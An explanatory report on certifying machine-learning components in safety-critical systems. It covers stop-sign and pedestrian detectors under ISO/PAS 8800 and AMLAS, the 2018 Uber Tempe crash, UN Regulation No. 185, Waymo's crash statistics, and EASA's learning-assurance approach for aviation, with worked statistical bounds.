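**Requirements on the component.** The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs it will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, they then work out how many of those frames need a correct detection for the car to stop in time.

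The resulting figure of 95% is an average, so a harmless detector and a lethal one can both meet it. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car records about 58 frames over the last 80 metres. A detector that misses each sign in two of these frames meets the requirement, and the car will still stop. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame also meets it, but the car will drive through the junction at the signs it misses. Also setting a requirement for each sign would distinguish the two detectors.

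Whether 99% is good enough for false detections also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop-sign detection every ten seconds on average. The car is safe only if the braking software waits until the sign is detected in several frames or checks it against a map.

**Requirements on the model.** Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real signs, and how well its boxes fit. To measure the fit, engineers divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. Because the score combines three safety requirements, a model can offset weak performance on one with strong performance on another. Hawkins writes that the developer must justify the threshold of 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three requirements, and that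 this involves calculating distances from the video images. Hawkins does not give the calculation.

The developers in the example had about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. They removed the signs that Britain does not use, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class, and left out some of the many speed limit signs. Heavy rain was too rare in the images, so they added it with generative AI.

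The last data requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. The listed conditions have 4 levels each of rain, fog and glare, and 3 each of ambient light, obscured view and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would require 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations are impossible, and merging classes reduces the number further, but the data can hardly contain more than a few examples of most of the remaining combinations. Data for a pedestrian detector would also have to cover clothing, posture and movement.

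**Architecture.** ISO/PAS 8800 requires measures outside the model to reduce the risk from its errors. In the example, a program checks each image before the network receives it and can reject one that is too dark or noisy. The car can then switch to a safe state. Other sources of information, such as satellite positioning, can support or contradict a detection.

The developers began with a network from an autonomous truck and trained many candidate models from it. They kept those that met both model requirements on the internal test images and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. A development log records the reasons for each choice.

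For verification, people who had no part in the development assembled a separate set of images. These included extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The most important test required the detector to perform at least as well as a competent human driver in fog. It kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but Hawkins gives no measurement of human drivers and no conversion from haze to metres of visibility, so the result doesn't yet show whether the detector met the requirement.

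Each step adds a branch to the assurance argument, a structured argument that the component is safe enough. The developer must also report known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. If the detector fails in thick fog, for example, they may decide that the car must not drive itself in those conditions.

**Monitoring in use.** The worked example stops before the car goes on sale. After that, ISO provides for collecting data from the road, evaluating new risks and periodically re-examining the assurance argument. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it must validate and approve the new version before sending it to cars.

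The specification leaves the choice of methods to the developer. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises the specification for stating what a developer must achieve without explaining how to verify or quantify it. ISO's catalogue already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### A complete safety case and its weakest link

SMIRK's safety case is an example of a finished argument for a pedestrian detector. Borg and colleagues built it with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins was also AMLAS's first author, and the stop-sign example has much the same structure. AMLAS has six stages, and each ends in a claim with evidence. The top claim is that the detector satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it throughout its operational design domain.

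| Stage | Claim | Evidence in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector satisfies its assigned safety requirements (top claim) | A system description and a hazard analysis; the argument assumes that the assigned requirements are right |
| 2. Requirements | The detector's requirements cover missed pedestrians and needless braking | A formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
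| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 simulated scenes with people and 100 with simple shapes; automatic checks |
| 4. Training | The developers chose and trained a suitable model | A development log; tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on images it has never seen | Tests by a separate team on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets them as part of the brake | 38 simulated drives, which the team repeated with small random changes |

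In all 25 main drives with a pedestrian, the car began to brake at the first possible moment, but it still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case the pedestrian was only 20 metres away and running towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly reduced its speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The car never braked for a shape such as a cone or a cube.

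Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. Their argument is weakest where it must address both missed pedestrians and false detections. By itself, the detector missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it produced false detections at a rate of 0.21% per image, more than twice the permitted 0.1%. The team therefore relied on a second network, an anomaly filter, to reject unfamiliar objects.

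This filter compresses the part of the image around a detection and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do so from the training images, so it reconstructs familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly, does not brake and leaves the situation to the driver. The filter cut false detections to 0.015%, but it raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%:

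| | Detector alone | With anomaly filter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test |

Most of the new misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The developers had trained the networks on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual clothes. By the published counts, the filter rejected 2,546 correct detections of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. He appears in about 31,000 of the close images, so the detector misses him about 8% of the time, above the limit of 7%. The detector meets the limit overall only because the other two figures in the verification set, a businesswoman and a child, lower the average. A separate requirement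 is that the detector recognise people whatever their appearance, but it has no numerical threshold.

The misses may matter more on the road than in the image counts, because once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly. A single wrong rejection could therefore stop the car from braking for that person at all. The car braked in all four of the main drives with the construction worker, but four successes are little evidence of how often this failure would occur.

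The last row of the table shows a mistake that traceability should have caught. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report used a limit of 3%. The complete system, at 2.3%, therefore passed the test without meeting the requirement.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of images suggests. All the people in the 208,884 verification images are copies of three figures, and nothing appears in the simulated landscape unless a script puts it there. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the network can learn about objects that are not people. An assessor could find all of these weaknesses because the team published its data and argument, which car manufacturers rarely do.

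Two recent proposals address such weaknesses. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* proposes using AI agents to invent rare and difficult test scenes. This could reveal gaps in the training data, such as the absence of construction workers, but it cannot show how many dangerous scenes remain undiscovered. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes Assurance 2.0, which requires the argument to include explicit reasons for doubting its claims. If somebody had thought of the filter's effect on unfamiliar clothing, SMIRK's developers would have had to list it as an objection and answer it.

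### One network from camera to steering wheel

Everything so far assumes the car contains a separate pedestrian detector. In a modular car, separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. An end-to-end car has a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the modular design as widespread in industry. End-to-end systems are simpler and have fewer components, but they are hard to interpret.

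Salay and colleagues saw this design as a deep challenge to ISO 26262. Their example was a 2016 network by Bojarski and colleagues that produced steering commands directly from sensor data, with no separate step for finding lanes or planning a path. An engineer might find a group of connections in such a network that responds to pedestrians, but the group emerged by chance in training. Retraining with slightly different data may change it arbitrarily, and any earlier evidence about it would then no longer be reliable. In some cases an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a modular system. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage the approach.

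ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude a network that reports no detections, since the specification covers any AI method and any vehicle function, but several steps of the stop-sign example no longer apply. The developer can still require the car to brake for pedestrians. A requirement to detect them in 95% of frames would be meaningless, because there are no detections or boxes to label or measure. For SMIRK, an assessor would have only the simulated drives, without the results for 208,884 images. To gather as much evidence, the developer would have to run a very large number of drives, and a failed drive would not show whether the network had missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance.

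*UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a hazard analysis for end-to-end cars. It extends STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands within a system, to five phases: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. The analysis divides the network into modules for perception, navigation, prediction and planning, and looks for unsafe interactions between them. This suits networks designed with such modules. The objection from 2017 still applies to networks without them, because the next training run might not reproduce the structure the analyst studied. Even when the analysis identifies hazards, it may not show that their rate is acceptable.

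Language models raise a further difficulty, because developers may want them to interpret a driver's requests or help make decisions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines two problems with using them in cars: slow responses and value alignment, which is whether a system acts in accordance with human values. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and one of its suggestions is an "ethical framework", so a safety engineer looking for a testable requirement finds a reference to ethics principles. According to the paper, the existing solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models.

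*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published work on end-to-end driving improves benchmark results and that formal guarantees remain rare. It predicts that practical systems will need a separate mechanism to monitor or limit the network while the car drives. Like the laser scanner around the warehouse robot, a simple mechanism could stop the car for any obstacle, but it could not tell a person from a traffic cone. A mechanism that braked only for pedestrians would need a separate pedestrian detector, which would lack the same specification.

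## Driverless cars in service, from the 2018 Tempe death to Waymo's record

Volvo had built a separate pedestrian detection and braking system into Uber's test cars, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software drove the car. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot issue regulations. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash using the car's own data.

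### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a converted Volvo SUV, carried a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, when its radar detected the woman about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
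|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
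| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman killed in Tempe as a pedestrian. Engineers should expect a learned component to misclassify objects, and ordinary design decisions made this error deadly. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either, because the goals the software could assign did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking somebody continuously as a pedestrian.

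The car planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. SMIRK's developers identified the same hazard. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the danger while the operator took over, but the car did not alert the operator.

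After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its software allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

Without the pause, the car could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but a simple calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit the pedestrian at between 30 and 35 mph. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph. The car missed a much better chance to slow down in the preceding four seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the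 original moment of impact and stopped in time.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

Investigators also listed Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. The human operator was the car's main protection in an emergency, but people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, an effect that psychologists call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It prohibited phones and had a camera pointed at the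 driver's seat, but it seldom checked the recordings, so it had little idea whether operators were paying attention. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

### What a standard would have caught

The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, would have helped little with the misclassification. The problem was a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448, which ISO did not publish until 2022. An engineer using ISO 21448 would call the missing goal of crossing the road a gap in the specification and the unstable classification a performance limitation. The situation was also easy to foresee, and a list of known hazardous scenarios should have included it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing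 outside crosswalks.

A hazard analysis should also have questioned the pause, because it left the response to one person who received no warning. It should have questioned switching off Volvo's automatic braking too, which Uber did to avoid possible interference between the two sets of radars. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system on. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, recreated the crash with a dummy and an unmodified Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

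A 2015 guideline from the engineering society SAE covered the training and oversight of test drivers, which is not the main subject of either ISO standard. The guideline was voluntary and contained no performance criteria. Uber's automated driving division had more than 1,000 employees and a list of core values, but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Like most sets of AI ethics principles, the list stated intentions, but it did not assign responsibility for assessing the risk of a test on a public road.

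Almost no binding rules applied to the software. The original Volvo met the federal safety standards, which did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke none of them by switching it off. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. Arizona required no application or safety plan for a test car with a person inside. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death.

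The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March. In July 2026, the agency opened a year of public comment on new guidance for automated driving, and that guidance will also be voluntary.

### Two rules built on a safety case

In April 2020, the safety organisation UL published UL 4600, its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, which requires a safety case covering essentially everything relevant to the vehicle's safety. The standard leaves the choice of technique to the developer, who may use lasers or only cameras, and separate components or a single network, but must argue that the result is safe. IEC 61508, by contrast, grades dozens of individual techniques. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who led the drafting with UL, said in UL's announcement that UL 4600 was flexible because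 the technology was changing so quickly.

Long lists of prompts remind developers of subjects the safety argument should address. In the current edition of *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the lists. The prompts make it harder to forget subjects such as pedestrians away from crosswalks, but they cannot ensure that the argument is sound. SMIRK's safety case had a claim and evidence at every stage and still contained a wrong limit.

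*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 as a supplement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it describes as insufficient for self-driving cars. Even if UL 4600 had existed in 2018, it would probably have changed little in Tempe, because it is meant for vehicles that operate without human supervision, and the NTSB did not expect it to contain comprehensive guidance for testing them. The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

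In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards made the safety case part of international regulation by adopting two texts on automated driving systems. The texts share a technical basis but differ in legal effect, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

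UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect within about a month. But the formal notice for Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on July 30, gives them six months to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, with fixed responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks. Uber had no such system in 2018. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, record data in the car, monitor the cars in service and report significant safety events.

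The rules set few fixed tests. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but the rules do not define that driver numerically. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that standard, and no approach would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore measure their cars against different drivers, and much would depend on how critically the authority reviews the safety case.

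Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that the drafting group was already discussing amendments in October 2026. Britain listed requirements that have no matching assessment in the regulation. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end cars need their own rules, partly because their accidents may be hard to explain. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the software had logged every classification and predicted path, but a single end-to-end network might produce neither.

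### How many miles without a failure

A safety case for a driverless car needs evidence that serious failures are rare. The most direct evidence is a long period of driving without a serious failure, and a short formula gives the length required.

Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is about 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n hours is about (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). A developer whose car has had no failures wants to rule out a rate as high as r with confidence C. The test must then be so long that a car with that rate would pass it by luck with a probability of only 1 − C:

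e^(−rn) = 1 − C

−rn = ln(1 − C)

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test has to last three times as long as the average interval between failures at the target rate. The same rule gives the figure of 30 million people whom the warehouse detector would have to recognise without a miss.

A target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the strictest end of SIL 4, requires about 3 billion hours. One car would need more than 340,000 years of continuous driving, and a million cars would need about four months. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

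3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is no worse than the average. To show that it causes at most a fifth as many deaths, it would have to drive almost 1.4 billion miles without one. A single death during the test would raise the 275-million-mile requirement to about 435 million.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

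Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, lists the miles its cars have driven with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These add up to 271 million miles through June 2026, and Waymo is the first developer to publish a record of this size.

The company counts every crash of a given severity that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault. It compares the count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The percentages and the published differences together imply the underlying counts:

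| Type of crash | Reported difference | Average human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 fewer (82%) | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 357 fewer (82%) | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 fewer (95%) | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance cannot explain a difference between 185 and 1,026. Waymo's count of serious injuries is only three, but if the human benchmark is right, the data still support a reduction of at least 87% in such injuries with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on these streets.

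The data support much weaker conclusions about deaths, which the table combines with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so one death more or less changes the comparison greatly. Waymo's distance is also slightly short of the 275-million-mile threshold, which applies only to a record with no deaths. The national rate includes country roads and motorways, whereas Waymo's miles come from cities. If city streets have a lower death rate, Waymo needs more miles to show that it matches that rate.

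The record also does not come near the targets of functional safety standards. At an average of 20 mph, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. If nothing dangerous had happened in that time, the formula would support a rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2.

Waymo's software updates weaken the inference further, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate and a retrained network may fail where the old one did not. Quartz (2026) gives a total of over 220 million miles through March 2026, which implies that the fleet drove about 50 million in the first three months of the year. Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes and half a death. Three months of driving is enough to tell whether a new version injures more people, but far too little to compare deaths.

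A cumulative figure can also hide a recent change. If the injury rate had doubled in those last three months, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown from 92% at 170 million miles to 95%, so recent versions are probably no worse than earlier ones. Separate figures for each version would be better evidence.

Deaths are too rare to assess safety quickly, but near misses can be counted instead. The European Commission presented a test of such indicators to the UN drafting group in October 2026, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was among the best indicators, ranking a crash as riskier than a normal drive about 88% of the time. An indicator like this could make it possible to assess an update within weeks. However, the recordings are of human drivers, and a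 network may crash in situations that look normal until the last moment, as in Tempe.

Outside researchers have confirmed part of Waymo's result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, the fourth city in the study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. This may be partly due to chance, because Austin contributes far fewer miles to Waymo's record than Phoenix or San Francisco, but an average over several cities can hide a bad result in one of them.

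According to Quartz, analysts object that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The journalist Andrew Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. In its defence, Waymo publishes its data and methods, ties its updates to the schedule for reporting crashes to NHTSA, and invites others to help improve the measurements. Some of its research has also passed peer review. Critics can therefore check the injury figures, but the cars have not driven enough miles to support conclusions about deaths, and their record covers only the roads where they have driven.

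### Recalls and the freeway bar

NHTSA can act on a safety defect even where it has no standard for the technology, so a driverless car can face a recall although no federal rule states how well it must drive. The Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo issued two safety recalls on one day in autumn 2026, and that one of them still had no fix at the end of November. A company can fix a software defect by sending out a new version, without bringing any car to a garage, but the update also changes the system whose record is being measured.

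On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the state did so because several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo replied that no collisions or injuries had resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

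The ban is consistent with the injury figures. Driving into a road closure does not add to the crash count if nobody is there, but there may be workers in the next one. California treated the behaviour itself as enough evidence of danger, while Arizona in 2018 had acted only after a death. California could also act readily because a company needs a state permit to test or operate driverless cars there.

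### Certifying yourself or asking first

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but in 2026 there was still no such standard for automated driving. Federal law therefore did not require companies to prove that their driverless cars drove safely before putting them on the road, though states such as California could require more.

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and the EU is likely to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval rules. A manufacturer with a weak safety case would then be denied approval, while an American manufacturer with the same weakness might learn of it from a recall.

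Regulators who approve cars before sale have to decide before the cars have driven enough miles to show statistically whether they are safe. Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles by carrying passengers. A European authority has to rely on simulations, limited road tests and the manufacturer's argument that the car is safe, so much of the evidence about rare accidents has to come from the monitoring and reporting required after approval.

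## How aviation plans to certify neural networks

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. For the most critical functions, they cannot base that decision on testing alone, because it would take billions of flight hours without a failure to show that the functions are reliable enough. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence of how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. Much of that evidence means little for a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement.

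### What DO-178C asks for

Certification evidence currently follows DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, calls it the classic example of a standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept as a way to comply with their rules.

Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they keep requirements and code traceable to each other. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests executed. If the tests never reached some code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

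The amount of coverage depends on the development assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition within a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | None, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |
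| E | None | None |

Each level from C upward includes the coverage of the level below it. For example, a program might sound a horn if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, one test in which the horn sounds is enough. Level B adds a test in which it stays silent. Level A requires three tests: one with the horn sounding, one with the aircraft low but its wheels down, and one with the wheels up but the aircraft high.

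### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

Suppose the requirement is to warn the pilot when another aircraft is less than 100 metres above or below. Let h be the height difference in hundreds of metres, positive when the other aircraft is higher. A programmer would write one line of code that warns if h is between −1 and 1, and a reviewer could match both numbers to the requirement.

A very small neural network can do the same job. Each of its neurons calculates a number from the input and replaces any negative result with zero:

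a = max(0, h)

b = max(0, −h)

score = 1 − a − b

The network warns if the score is above zero. A single test with an aircraft 50 metres above gives a score of 0.5 and a correct warning. The test also executes every line, so statement coverage is 100%.

Now suppose that training had produced a slightly different weight:

score = 1 − a − 1.6b

The test at 50 metres above still gives 0.5. A second test, at 50 metres below, activates the other neuron and gives 0.2, which is also a correct warning. But for an aircraft 80 metres below, the score is −0.28 and the pilot gets no warning. Both networks have the same code and the same coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about full-sized networks.

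A programmer can also type a wrong number, and coverage would not reveal that either. The difference is that a reviewer can compare the programmer's number with the requirement. With a network, this comparison soon becomes impossible. Here is another one for the same task:

c = max(0, h + 10)

d = max(0, h)

score = c − 2d − 9

This network gives exactly the same score as the first correct network unless the other aircraft is more than 1,000 metres below. The 100-metre limit appears nowhere in it and results only from the combination of weights. In the first network, one neuron handles aircraft above and the other handles aircraft below, but here neuron c responds to both, so nobody can say which weight implements the words "or below". Training could produce either network, or countless others, depending on its random starting numbers. A network for camera images may have millions of weights,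 and nobody has an equation for the correct answer to check them against.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give confidence in a component's data, training and resulting behaviour. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), describes these steps. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work with a person and take some decisions themselves under human oversight. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to its objectives in a certification project, so applicants know what to expect.

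The steps form a W in a diagram, instead of the usual V. Work goes down from requirements to data and training, up to a verified model, down again to code for the aircraft's computer, and up to tests of the complete system. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing guidance among the uses of AI. Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot where it is.

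The company begins with the operational design domain, which it describes as a list of parameters with ranges, such as distance to the runway, angle of approach and time of day. It adds parameters that matter only to the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ranges may be narrower than those for the aircraft, in which case the crew may land in weather where the network must not assist them. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the network review the list. This step produces requirements and parameters that still trace to the aircraft's intended operation in the usual way.

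The company then specifies how accurate the images and labels must be, how to protect the files from corruption, and how completely the images must cover the domain. It divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set that shares no image with the other two. The test images should ideally come from real flights, with synthetic images where appropriate, for example at the limits of what the aircraft can do. To check for gaps, the company can divide the domain into boxes and count the images in each. Dividing each of five parameters into ten intervals already gives 100,000 boxes. As evidence, the company produces a record that lets an assessor follow every image back to its source and reproduce every change to it, so the data remain traceable even though the weights are not.

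Before training, the company must specify the network's design, the loss function, the performance it expects and the sensitivity to disturbances it will tolerate. It must also confirm that the network cannot keep learning in service, because EASA currently does not accept such systems. Training then yields curves showing how the error fell, validation results, and evidence that repeating the training produces a comparable network.

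To verify the model, the company runs it on the test set and passes the error rate to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system. The company also tests the model's stability under normal disturbances, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in snow or fog, on images from outside the domain, and on images altered to cause errors. If the model fails and the company changes the data or the training in response, the test set may no longer be independent, and the company may have to collect a new one.

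The verified model still has to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the one used for training. Engineers freeze the weights, remove whatever only training needed, and may store numbers with fewer digits. They must identify each change and show that it has not harmed the model's behaviour. DO-178C can be used again from this point, because the frozen model gives programmers an exact specification of what the code must calculate. The hardware standard, DO-254, can be used too, except that EASA expects to need new guidance for graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks.

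In the final verification, the company repeats the test set on the aircraft's computer, explains any difference from the earlier results, and tests the network with the real camera connected. It also checks its earlier verification work. One of these checks, which takes the place of structural coverage, is that the tests include every pair of domain parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 1,125 pairs of intervals, compared with 9.8 million complete combinations, so covering the pairs is feasible. This would expose a network that fails in fog with a low sun, but could miss one that fails only when the runway is also wet.

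EASA does not yet trust these steps for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as saying that it will initially accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. An applicant also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### How many images fix an error rate

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Generalisation is a model's ability to handle data it has not seen. A generalisation bound is a limit, with a stated probability, on the gap between the model's error rate in development and its error rate in service.

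Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for a finished model and a separate test set. Let p be the true error rate and q the rate measured on n independent test images. The chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most:

2e^(−2nε²)

Suppose the company wants to fix the error rate to within 0.001 with 99% confidence. It sets this chance to 0.01 and solves for n:

2e^(−2nε²) = 0.01

n = ln(200) / (2ε²)

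n = 5.298 / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 2.65 million

A margin ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many images. The figure of 2.65 million is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate. If that rate is about 0.002, the usual approximation for rare errors gives roughly 13,000 images for the same margin. If the network makes no errors at all, about 4,600 images are enough to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.001.

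All three numbers require images that played no part in the development. Developers would like to use the much larger training set too, but a complex model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new data. Bounds that rely on training data therefore include a penalty for complexity. The concept paper gives one that uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For N training images and an accepted risk δ that the bound fails, the gap is below:

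√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

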